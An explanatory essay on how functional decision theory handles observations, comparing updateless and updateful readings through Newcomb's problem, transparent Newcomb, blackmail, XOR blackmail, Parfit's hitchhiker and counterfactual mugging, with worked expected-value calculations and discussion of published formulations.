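# Updateless and updateful readings of functional decision theory in problems with observations

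## What does it mean to choose before or after an observation?

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* as an alternative to the two standard accounts, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). An agent who follows FDT treats her decision as the output of a procedure. She picks the output that would lead to the best outcome, counting everything that depends on that output, including other people's accurate predictions of it.

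This advice is ambiguous when the agent learns something before she chooses, because "best" can mean best given what she believed beforehand or best given what she believes now. The two readings nearly always lead to the same action in everyday decisions, but in some problems with predictors, two people who both think they are applying FDT can recommend opposite actions because they read "best" differently.

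### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

According to CDT, EDT and FDT, an agent should maximise expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much she values it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if she performs the act.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why the "if" matters. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass anyway, and also if he is going to fail, so he may as well not study. He wrongly holds his chance of passing constant, when studying raises it. Suppose passing has a utility of 100, the effort of studying has a utility of −10, and studying raises his chance of passing from 50% to 80%. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, compared with 50 for not studying.

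The three theories disagree about how to read that "if". The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left box B empty if it predicted that she would take both. Dollars stand for utility throughout.

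An EDT agent evaluates each option by what she should expect on learning that she had chosen it. If she learns that she took one box, box B is 99% likely to be full, so her expected payoff is $990,000. If she learns that she took both, she has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000. Her expected payoff is then only $11,000, so she takes one box.

A CDT agent considers only what her act causes. The predictor has already made its prediction, so nothing she does now affects the contents of box B. If *p* is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. This holds for every value of *p*, so she takes both boxes. Sjölander (2026) contrasts CDT with EDT in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among agents who in fact do *a*, while CDT maximises E(U(a)), the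 average utility if something from outside the situation set the act to *a*.

An FDT agent asks what would happen if the procedure she is now running produced one answer or the other. The predictor is good because it has an accurate model of that procedure, so she cannot sensibly imagine the procedure's answer changing while the prediction stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 without needing to exchange a signal. Reasoning this way, she values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, so she takes one box.

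The figures match EDT's, but the reasoning differs, and the two theories give different answers in another old problem. Suppose a lesion both makes people enjoy smoking and gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the usual analysis, an EDT agent refrains because smoking would be bad news about her health. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her decision procedure and she has no reason to suppose that it would change if her answer did. A CDT agent also smokes. All three theories lead to the same choice when an agent's act is correlated only with things the act causes, which is roughly the case for most ordinary choices.

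Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that philosophers have debated Newcomb's problem for fifty-seven years without agreeing on which theory is right. Neal argues for CDT and holds that with any predictor people could build today, the rational choice is to take both boxes. A nearly perfect predictor, Neal argues, would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts. The chooser could not then tell whether she was the original or the simulation, so CDT would recommend taking one box.

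Neal also lists the conditions that make something a Newcomb problem, two of which matter here. The participant may know everything about the set-up except the prediction, and nothing she knows while deliberating should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy, whichever act she considers. She sees the $1,000 in box A, but she would have seen it whatever the prediction was, so she learns nothing from it about box B. Glass boxes would break both conditions. Someone who can see the million knows that the predictor expected her to take one box, so the prediction is certainly right if she takes one and certainly wrong if she takes both.

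### Deciding the night before and deciding on the day

Here, an *observation* is something the agent learns before choosing that could have turned out otherwise. Her *prior* probabilities are those she holds before the observation, and her *posterior* probabilities are those she holds after it. By Bayes' law, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is its prior probability times the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the observation.

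An *action* is what the agent does on a particular occasion. A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action for each possible observation. With two possible observations and two possible actions, there are four policies.

A commuter looks at the sky before leaving home and decides whether to carry an umbrella. Out of 100 mornings at this time of year, 50 are cloudy and 50 are clear. Rain follows on 30 of the cloudy mornings and 5 of the clear ones. Her prior probability of rain is therefore 35%, and her posterior is 60% if she sees cloud and 10% if she sees clear sky. She values a dry day without the umbrella at 10, a rainy day without it at 0, and any day with it at 7, because it is a nuisance to carry.

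Suppose she looks first and then decides. If the sky is cloudy, carrying the umbrella is worth 7 and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she carries it. If the sky is clear, carrying it is still worth 7 and leaving it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she leaves it.

Now suppose she has to fix a rule the night before, with only the prior to go on.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
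| Always carry | 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 7 | 7 |
| Carry only under cloud | 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 9 | 8 |
| Carry only under clear sky | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 7 | 5.5 |
| Never carry | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 9 | 6.5 |

Under the best policy, she does on each kind of morning exactly what she would have chosen after looking. This doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because the value of a policy is a sum with one term for cloudy mornings and one for clear mornings, and her plan for each kind of morning appears only in its own term. She can therefore maximise each term separately. The weight on a term, here 0.5, doesn't affect which action is best within it.

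Economists call this agreement dynamic consistency. Galanis (2019) formulates it as the requirement that a plan is optimal by the agent's updated preferences if and only if it is optimal by her earlier ones. Standard expected utility theory meets this requirement. Galanis pairs it with a second requirement, consequentialism, which says that preferences after an observation do not depend on events that did not happen. The commuter satisfies both. Once she has seen cloud, she can ignore clear mornings, because nothing she does on a cloudy morning affects what happens on clear ones.

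The same agreement appears in Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which introduced updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT. It describes an algorithm that never explicitly revises its probabilities and chooses outputs by their consequences across all the cases its preferences cover. In one example, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the algorithm must give a probability that the next ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its answers. The rule with the best average score over all possible orders is to report the share of red among the balls still in the urn, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. These are the ordinary posterior probabilities, so the algorithm gives the same answers as an agent who updates.

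### What a predictor changes

The umbrella argument assumed that what the commuter does on cloudy mornings affects neither how clear mornings turn out nor how often mornings are cloudy. A predictor or a copy of the agent can make either assumption false.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a card game in which choosing after the observation does worse than choosing before it. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob's payoffs make it best for him to state his true belief, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks.

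Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is the kind of player who shows low cards, Bob will assume a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws high. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. Before the deal, she would therefore want to commit to never showing her card. Once she sees that her card is low, she knows that showing it would save her 25 cents, and that a policy of hiding low cards would benefit her only if she had drawn a high one.

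The second assumption fails when a predictor chooses what the agent sees by forecasting her reaction. The weights in the sum then depend on her policy. Demski and Garrabrant mention an extreme case, an agent who resolves to do the opposite of whatever prediction she hears. An accurate predictor cannot tell her its prediction, so her policy for responding to that observation ensures that she never receives it.

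When choosing before an observation and choosing after it lead to different actions, a decision theory must specify which to follow. A theory is *updateless* if it evaluates options using the probabilities the agent held before the observation, and *updateful* if it uses probabilities revised after it. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* applies this distinction to EDT. The updateful agent takes the available action that is best on her updated beliefs, while the updateless agent takes the action prescribed by the policy that was best on her prior. Both methods give the same answer in the umbrella case, but they give different answers when Alice sees her low card.

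Transparent Newcomb is one of the two standard test cases. An agent faces two transparent boxes, one of which contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other, box B, if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only box B on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full and must choose whether to take box B alone or both boxes.

In counterfactual mugging, a trustworthy predictor decides what it will do before it tosses a fair coin. On tails, it will ask the agent for $100. On heads, it will give her $10,000 if and only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, the agent knows all of this, and the predictor asks for the $100.

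In transparent Newcomb, the agent's response affects whether she sees full boxes. In counterfactual mugging, the coin alone determines what she sees, and her response affects what she would have received if the coin had landed the other way. Demski and Garrabrant regard their card game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

Anyone who writes test questions about these problems, for students or for language models, has to know which reading of FDT the answer key follows. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) classify six theories by whether they are evidential, causal or functional, and whether they are updateful or updateless. Their table lists FDT, which they treat as updateless, alongside a variant called updateful FDT. The two give the same answers in ordinary Newcomb and in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact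 copy, where there is no observation to update on, but opposite answers in transparent Newcomb.

An answer key that gives only "the FDT answer" is clear for ordinary Newcomb but ambiguous for transparent Newcomb. More detail about the boxes or the predictor's track record would not remove the ambiguity, because the two readings can give different answers even when the problem is fully described. If a language model's answer differs from the key, the scorer marks it wrong whether the model misapplied FDT or correctly applied the other reading.

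## What does the published theory say to do with an observation?

In the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares give for FDT, an observation changes only which output of the agent's decision procedure she imagines being different, not her probabilities. The published theory is therefore updateless, although a misprinted expression and a few loosely worded remarks in the literature leave room for other readings.

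### The two equations

CDT, EDT and FDT differ in how they work out the probability that an outcome would come about if the agent, having observed *x*, did *a*. For CDT and FDT, equations (3) and (4) of the FDT paper are:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | The agent's probabilities for the variables in her model |
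| G | A graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. In CDT the arrows are causal. In FDT they also cover logical dependence, such as a prediction's dependence on the procedure it models |
| x | What the agent has observed |
| argmaxₐ | Picks the action *a* that makes the expression after it as large as possible |
| E and V | V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value under the conditions listed after the bar |
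| do(…) | Sets a variable to a chosen value and recalculates everything downstream of it in G, leaving the rest as it was |
| ACT = a | The agent physically performs *a* |
| OBS = x | Keeps only the cases in which the agent observes *x* |

The expression FDT(P, G, x) occurs twice in the second equation. On the left, it is the action the theory recommends. Inside the do-operator, where the paper underlines the inputs, it is a variable in the agent's model. This variable, the logical node, stands for whatever her decision function outputs when it receives P, G and x. She doesn't need to know its value in advance, because she sets it to each option in turn and compares the results.

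A CDT agent intervenes on her physical act, and an FDT agent intervenes on the logical node. If they see *y* instead of *x*, the CDT agent conditions on OBS = y instead of OBS = x, while the FDT agent intervenes on FDT(P, G, y) instead of FDT(P, G, x). Equation (4) has no OBS term, and neither do two alternative formulas that Yudkowsky and Soares mention. One uses an operator, not yet defined, that makes a logical sentence true. The other conditions on the node's value instead of intervening on it.

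The commuter who sees cloud has to decide whether to carry her umbrella. The CDT equation discards the clear mornings, so carrying it has an expected utility of 7 and leaving it has 4. Equation (4) includes the clear mornings. If *c* is the expected utility of whatever she does on them, carrying the umbrella under cloud has an expected utility of 0.5 × 7 + 0.5*c*, and leaving it has 0.5 × 4 + 0.5*c*. The clear mornings add the same amount to both options, so carrying the umbrella is still better, though by 1.5 instead of 3.

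With a predictor, the discarded cases no longer cancel. The FDT agent's graph for transparent Newcomb has one logical node for seeing a full box and another for seeing an empty one, and the prediction determines which node controls her act. When she sees a full box, she intervenes on the "full" node. If she sets it to two-boxing, the prediction changes, the box is probably empty, and the "empty" node controls what she does. She is therefore evaluating an output her body might never carry out, because it might exist only in the predictor's model of her.

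### Cases that the observation has ruled out

A blackmail problem in the FDT paper shows most clearly that the agent uses her prior probabilities. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish damaging material about herself and the agent, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the agent can stop it. Running the program also sends the agent a letter. The blackmailer runs it if and only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent has received the letter.

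A CDT or EDT agent pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An FDT agent considers what would happen if her decision procedure responded to such a letter by paying or by refusing. If it pays, she gets blackmailed and loses $1,000. If it refuses, a perfect predictor never sends the letter, so she refuses.

Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that the agent will pay. Refusing now costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000. The FDT agent refuses with the letter in her hand, even though she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that she is about to lose a million dollars. At an error rate above 0.1%, she would pay. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, but the expected loss would then be only $110, so this is presumably a slip for 0.11%.)

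An agent who had conditioned on the letter would not need the error rate, because refusing would cost her $1,000,000 whether such mistakes happened once in a thousand times or once in a million. The FDT agent's choice depends on how likely the letter was to arrive, so she must be weighing that probability from a standpoint before it arrived.

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate the complaint that the agent ignores information. They reply that she does respond to the letter, because without it she would have intervened on a different node. This is a fair reply to the charge that her behaviour can't vary with what she sees. But it won't satisfy someone who thinks evidence should also rule out possibilities, since the letter rules out none in her calculation.

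Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, present the theory with a shorter formula:

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(o[a, s])

Here *s* is a state of the world, o[a, s] is the outcome of doing *a* in that state, and the sum runs over all states. Even the name of the node no longer includes the observation. The later journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains that the agent's observations are still among the inputs to her algorithm, but the notation leaves them out because each problem specifies them.

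The journal version applies the formula to a problem called XOR blackmail. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and will not pay. She receives the letter.

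The calculation covers the four combinations of termites or no termites and letter or no letter. Her answer affects whether the letter comes but not whether she has termites. If *t* is the probability of termites, then in the paper paying is worth −1,001,000*t* − 1,000(1 − *t*) and refusing is worth −1,000,000*t*. This makes refusing better by $1,000 whatever *t* is. It slightly overstates the gap, because it charges her $1,000 even when no letter arrives. An agent disposed to pay gets the letter only when she has no termites, so the true gap is 1,000(1 − *t*). Refusing is still better unless termites are certain.

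The result depends on including the two states without a letter. If the calculation had set the agent's answer and then kept only the states in which the letter arrives, paying would have meant no termites and a loss of $1,000, while refusing would have meant termites and a loss of $1,000,000. The formula would then have favored paying.

### Where other readings come from

The misprint is in the FDT paper's treatment of transparent Newcomb. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the FDT agent chooses the *a* that maximises

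E(V | do(FDT(P, G, full) = a, OBS = full)

The expression has three opening brackets and two closing ones, and it contains the OBS term that equation (4) lacks. If the missing bracket belongs after the first *a*, the agent sets the logical node and then keeps only the cases in which she sees a full box. This is the intervene-then-condition rule, one of several possible updateful rules. Under it, the agent should take both boxes, because the million is there in every remaining case and the second box adds $1,000.

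That can't be what the authors meant. Just before the expression, they write that the FDT agent does not react to observations by conditioning. The sums just after it include a 1% chance that the predictor errs and a one-boxer finds box B empty, a case that conditioning on a full box would exclude. They also conclude that the agent takes one box. The paper's CDT and EDT expressions for the same problem both end in "OBS = full", so the term is probably left over from those. Still, a reader who copied this line into a program or an answer key would get the opposite of the answer the paper defends.

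A less obvious gap is that Yudkowsky and Soares give no general rule for dividing what the agent knows between P and the observation *x*. They allow an agent's model of the world to be a probability distribution "updated on her observations thus far". If P already included *x*, equation (4) would use posterior probabilities without needing an OBS term. Their account of how FDT responds to observations rules this out for *x* itself, but doesn't settle what else belongs in P. Their examples suggest a working convention. In XOR blackmail, the rumour is part of the set-up and presumably already reflected in P, while the letter is the observation that selects the node. "Before the observation" then means before the observation that selects the node, not before the agent had learned anything.

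Statements about the theory's ancestry support both readings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, announced the Damascus paper in *New paper* (2017). The announcement describes FDT as the successor to timeless decision theory, an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky that "made the mistake of conditioning on observations", and as a generalisation of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). This supports the updateless reading. But a note to the same announcement describes FDT as an umbrella category with fewer philosophical commitments than UDT. It adds that MIRI's researchers tend to hold further commitments, including some about updatelessness.

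On that description, someone could accept the core of FDT, that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision function, and reject the rest. But the note gives no formula for such a view, and the equations in both papers are updateless. The note is stronger evidence that the name "FDT" was used loosely from the start than that equation (4) has two meanings.

In a footnote, Soares and Levinstein say that their favoured version of FDT differs from the printed one in "a few more important" ways, but they don't list these and instead refer readers to Dai's 2009 post. The XOR blackmail calculation in the journal version counts against the guess that the favoured version doesn't update and the printed one does.

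### Choosing an action and choosing a policy

In footnotes 7 and 16 of the FDT paper, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would prefer a formulation in which the agent chooses a policy and then looks up what it prescribes for the observation she has made. In the simpler equation (4), the agent chooses one action for the one observation received. They say that, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with more than one agent. A participant in the forum thread *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory* disputes this with a case involving one agent and a predictor, but the disagreement is about which updateless theory to prefer.

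In remarks quoted in the *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory* thread, Soares says that much of what he used to credit to "policy selection" comes from not updating on observations. His example is blackmail, which FDT agents refuse because of what refusing does in the world where no blackmail arrives. The footnotes could easily give the impression that the action-choosing version is updateful and that the authors' preferred version repairs it. Earlier terminology encourages this impression. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) names two then-recent insights, logical counterfactuals and "policy selection", and the second name suggests that choosing policies is what matters.

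We can check this using the blackmail program with an error rate of 0.09%. The agent can choose either an action or a policy, and she can use either prior or posterior probabilities, so there are four combinations. She has nothing to decide if no letter comes, so the only policies to compare are paying on receipt and refusing on receipt. For the posterior rows, we set her choice and then keep only the cases in which the letter arrives.

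| What she chooses | Probabilities | Expected loss if she pays | Expected loss if she refuses | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action | Prior | $1,000 | $900 | Refuse |
| A policy | Prior | $1,000 | $900 | Refuse |
| An action | Posterior | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |
| A policy | Posterior | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |

Switching from an action to a policy changes nothing here, while switching from prior to posterior probabilities reverses the answer.

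Equation (4) chooses an action using prior probabilities, as does UDT 1.0, Dai's original proposal. *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes the decision as choosing an output string when given an input string that holds all the agent's memories and sensory data, which closely resembles choosing the value of a node labelled with *x*. The version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer chooses a policy using prior probabilities, as does UDT 1.1. Ordinary CDT and EDT choose an action using posterior probabilities. No well-known theory chooses a policy using posterior probabilities, the remaining combination.

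### The 2023 taxonomy

MacDermott and colleagues explain why that last combination has attracted so little interest. They draw decision problems as graphs in which each ordinary variable is paired with a second variable that represents the mechanism producing its value. For a decision D, this mechanism is the agent's decision rule, written D̃. If the agent makes only one decision, this rule is her policy. An accurate prediction depends on the rule, and the act depends on both the rule and what the agent observes.

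FDT is defined as choosing the rule that maximises E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)], where U is utility and d̃ is a candidate rule. This is one of six formulas, in which Obs stands for what the agent has observed.

| | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | E[U ∣ D, Obs] | E[U ∣ do(D), Obs] | E[U ∣ do(D), Obs] |
| Updateless | E[U ∣ D̃] | E[U ∣ do(D̃)] | E[U ∣ do(D̃)] |

The causal and functional formulas look identical because the difference lies in the graph. In a causal graph, intervening on an agent's rule changes only that agent. In what MacDermott and colleagues call a logical-causal graph, it changes everything that runs the same procedure. This matters in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, where updateless CDT defects and FDT cooperates, but not in transparent Newcomb, where the updateless versions of EDT, CDT and FDT all take one box. MacDermott and colleagues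 conclude that FDT takes one box there because it doesn't condition on the observation, not because of its unusual account of dependence.

The same graph shows why choosing a policy is not enough to make an agent one-box. In transparent Newcomb, an agent's rule affects her payoff through her act and through the prediction. If she conditions on seeing a full box, she holds the prediction fixed, and her rule can affect the payoff only through her act. Her best rule is then to take both boxes, just as it would be if she were choosing an action. MacDermott and colleagues say it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent who conditions on her observation does differently by choosing a rule instead of an action. They therefore prefer the term "updatelessness" to "policy selection", and write all their updateful theories as choosing D.

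They also state that acting as one would have precommitted to act requires two changes from CDT: choosing the rule instead of the action, and no longer conditioning on observations. That seems to conflict with equation (4), which is updateless but chooses an action. In footnote 8, they acknowledge that FDT as published selects only the action that the rule outputs on the current observation, warn against mistaking this for updatefulness, and explain that, for simplicity, they treat FDT as selecting the whole rule.

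The conflict disappears if one thinks of a rule as a list with one entry for each possible observation. Intervening on D̃ rewrites the whole list. Intervening on the logical node FDT(P, G, full) rewrites only the entry for a full box, but the predictor consults that entry, so it still affects the prediction. Intervening on D changes the physical act after the predictor has finished and leaves the list unchanged. In equation (4), "action" means an entry in the list, while in CDT it means the physical act.

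In the taxonomy, "EDT" and "CDT" without a qualifier mean the updateful versions, while "FDT" means the updateless one. MacDermott and colleagues say they know of no earlier updateful variant of FDT in the literature, though they see some similarity to a 2012 proposal by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. They only briefly describe how to model the variant, which uses the graph for FDT but reverses the arrow between the rule and the decision, so that choosing an act logically affects the rule. They expect it to disagree with EDT in XOR blackmail, where EDT pays. The intervene-then-condition rule also pays there, so "updateful FDT" covers at least two rules that can give different answers.

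## What does each reading answer in transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging?

An updateless agent who sees the million in transparent Newcomb takes only box B, and in counterfactual mugging she pays the $100. An agent who takes her observation as settled, and so considers only the cases that fit it, takes both boxes and keeps her $100. CDT, EDT and the intervene-then-condition rule all do this in these two problems. (An updateful rule could also let the observation itself change when the agent imagines choosing differently, and it may then give other answers.)

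### Two full boxes

In transparent Newcomb, the predictor fills box B or leaves it empty according to how it expects the agent to respond to two full boxes. Suppose it is right about that response 99% of the time. The agent may find box B full or empty, and she may take one box or two in each case, so she has four policies. Before she looks, they have these values:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Calculation | Expected value |
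|---|---|---|---|
| Take B only | Take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take B only | Take B only | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take B only | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 | $10,010 |

The predictor considers only how she would respond to a full box, so on both readings she may as well take the $1,000 if the box is empty. If the box is full, a policy of one-boxing has an expected value of $990,010, compared with $11,000 for two-boxing, so an updateless agent takes one box.

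Yudkowsky and Soares leave her response to an empty box open and write *q* for the probability that she takes both boxes there. One-boxing on a full box is then worth $990,000 + $10*q* and two-boxing is worth $10,010 + $990*q*, so one-boxing is far better whatever *q* is. (They print $10,010 as "$110,00". MacDermott and colleagues also arrive at $990,010 and $11,000, but the sum in their footnote for the lower figure uses $1,000,000 where it needs $1,001,000.)

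Now suppose she has looked and treats it as settled that box B is full. Taking only box B is then worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000, regardless of the predictor's accuracy, so she takes both.

Both calculations are correct. Imagine 1,000 people who would one-box on seeing a full box and 1,000 who would two-box. About 990 of the one-boxers and 10 of the two-boxers find the million. Among the people who see a full box, each two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than each one-boxer. Across all 2,000 people, the one-boxers average $990,010 and the two-boxers $11,000, because 990 of the two-boxers see an empty box. Only the updateless comparison includes those 990 people.

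MacDermott and colleagues point out that a CDT or EDT agent, who would two-box on seeing a full box, would accept an earlier binding commitment to one-box in that case, since it would raise her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. The two readings therefore agree that the commitment is worth making, but they disagree about what an agent should do if she made no commitment and now sees the million in front of her.

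### How accurate the predictor has to be

Let *r* be the predictor's accuracy. A one-boxer finds box B full with probability *r*, and a two-boxer finds it full with probability 1 − *r*. One-boxing therefore raises the chance of a full box by 2*r* − 1. It costs her $1,000, but only when the box is full, which for a one-boxer happens with probability *r*. An updateless agent takes one box if

(2*r* − 1) × $1,000,000 > *r* × $1,000

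This holds when *r* is above 1,000/1,999, or about 50.03%. The predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss, because the million is so much larger than the $1,000. If box A held $500,000 instead of $1,000, the threshold would be two-thirds.

An agent who takes the full box as settled has no such threshold and two-boxes whether the predictor is right 51% or 99.9% of the time. But if the predictor is always right, no two-boxer ever sees a full box, so the intervene-then-condition rule has no cases from which to calculate the value of two-boxing. The rule therefore gives an answer only if the predictor has some chance of error, however small.

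Neal requires the predictor in ordinary Newcomb to be equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take two. Neal contrasts this with the philosopher Isaac Levi's reading, on which accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. The difference also matters in the transparent version. Suppose 99 people in 100 would take both boxes on seeing a full one. A predictor that predicts two-boxing for everyone is 99% accurate by Levi's measure, but it never fills the box, so nobody gains by being a one-boxer.

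If the two rates differ, let *r*₁ be the predictor's accuracy for one-boxers and *r*₂ its accuracy for two-boxers. An updateless agent then takes one box if

(*r*₁ + *r*₂ − 1) × $1,000,000 > *r*₁ × $1,000

The bracketed term is how much her response changes the chance of a full box. A predictor that is right about 60% of one-boxers and only 45% of two-boxers still fills the box more often for one-boxers, 60% of the time compared with 55%. That 5-point difference is worth $50,000 to her, and the expected cost of one-boxing is $600.

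### Predicting an act and predicting a response

In some versions of transparent Newcomb, the predictor fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent will take one box, and the rule doesn't specify what she sees when she chooses. An agent can then make the predictor wrong every time by resolving to take both boxes if the million is there and only box B if it isn't. If the predictor expects one-boxing, it fills the box and she takes both. If it expects two-boxing, it leaves the box empty and she takes one. No predictor can be 99% accurate about her, so the problem as stated cannot arise for her.

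If the predictor instead predicts her response to a full box, it can still make mistakes, but no policy guarantees that it will. It predicts that she would take both boxes on seeing the million, so it leaves box B empty. She then takes only box B and gets nothing. Her choice doesn't contradict the prediction, which was about what she would do if box B were full.

The two kinds of prediction differ for two of the four policies:

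| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Which prediction of her act would come true? | What does a perfect predictor of her response to a full box do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B only | Take B only | One-boxing | Fills box B |
| Take B only | Take both | Either | Fills box B |
| Take both | Take B only | Neither | Leaves it empty |
| Take both | Take both | Two-boxing | Leaves it empty |

In the standard version, an updateless agent follows the policy for which either prediction comes true. If the predictor instead forecasts her act, the problem does not settle what this policy is worth. A predictor could have a perfect record with agents who follow it either by always leaving box B empty, so that each takes both boxes and gets $1,000, or by always filling it, so that each takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. She might then do better to take only box B even when it is empty, because one-boxing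 would be the only prediction of her act that could come true. The looser wording can thus change the updateless advice about an empty box as well as create a paradox.

MacDermott and colleagues propose as a general principle that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule, not on her act. Her act depends on what she sees, which depends on the prediction. If the prediction also depended on the act, the dependence would be circular, which their graphs do not allow. Replacing causation with correlation doesn't help. The claim that box B is full in 99% of the cases where the agent takes one box, and empty in 99% of the cases where she takes two, is false of an agent who always does the opposite of what the predictor expects. They note that the philosopher Christopher Meacham avoids the difficulty by forbidding agents to follow such policies, but they prefer to have the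 predictor forecast the response to one observation, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, which leaves the agent free to adopt any policy.

The answers also depend on which observation the predictor considers. Suppose it fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only box B on seeing it *empty*. An agent who would do that, but would take both boxes if B were full, has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990. An agent who would always take both has an expected value of $11,000. In the rare case where the updateless agent finds box B empty, she leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing. An agent who treats the empty box as settled takes the $1,000. In this version the readings disagree about an empty box and agree about a full one, which is the reverse of the standard problem.

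### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one-boxing in transparent Newcomb is equivalent to paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. In that problem, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and will leave her behind if she seems unlikely to pay. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. She has reached the city and must decide whether to pay.

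A disposition to pay, valued from the desert, is worth 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990. A disposition to refuse is worth 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000, so the updateless agent pays. An agent who takes her arrival as settled compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing, so she refuses.

Adding $1,001,000 to every outcome of the hitchhiker problem turns it into transparent Newcomb:

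| Hitchhiker | Value | Value plus $1,001,000 | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the city and pays | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | Finds box B full and takes it alone |
| Reaches the city and refuses | $0 | $1,001,000 | Finds box B full and takes both |
| Dies in the desert | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 | Finds box B empty and takes both |

Adding a constant to every outcome cannot change which option is best, so each reading gives the same answer in both problems, with the same accuracy threshold of about 50.03%. Unlike the hitchhiker in the desert, the agent who finds box B empty still has a choice to make, but this doesn't affect the comparison because taking both boxes is plainly right when B is empty.

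Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, works through the problem with a driver who is right only 70% of the time. Paying is then worth −$300,700 and refusing −$700,000, so an FDT agent still pays. Topper describes the agent as reasoning, once in the city, that if she did not pay, she would probably have been left in the desert. Topper grants that this sounds strange, since the journey is over. A human driver could plausibly be right 70% of the time, however. Topper argues that people give away some of their intentions, since otherwise poker players would gain nothing by studying each other's faces.

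Many people would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker but take both boxes in transparent Newcomb. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because the second box of money is vivid in Newcomb while the prospect of death is vivid in the hitchhiker problem, and because refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. This moral element makes the hitchhiker problem a poorer test of which reading someone follows. An agent who takes her arrival as settled may still pay because she cares about keeping her word, and so give the same answer as an updateless agent.

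### Paying after tails

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the predictor is never wrong. The agent has seen the coin land tails and must decide whether to hand over $100. It knows that if the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given $10,000 to an agent that pays on tails.

Before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 and a disposition to refuse is worth nothing, so the updateless agent pays. An agent who treats tails as settled loses $100 if she pays and nothing if she refuses, so she refuses.

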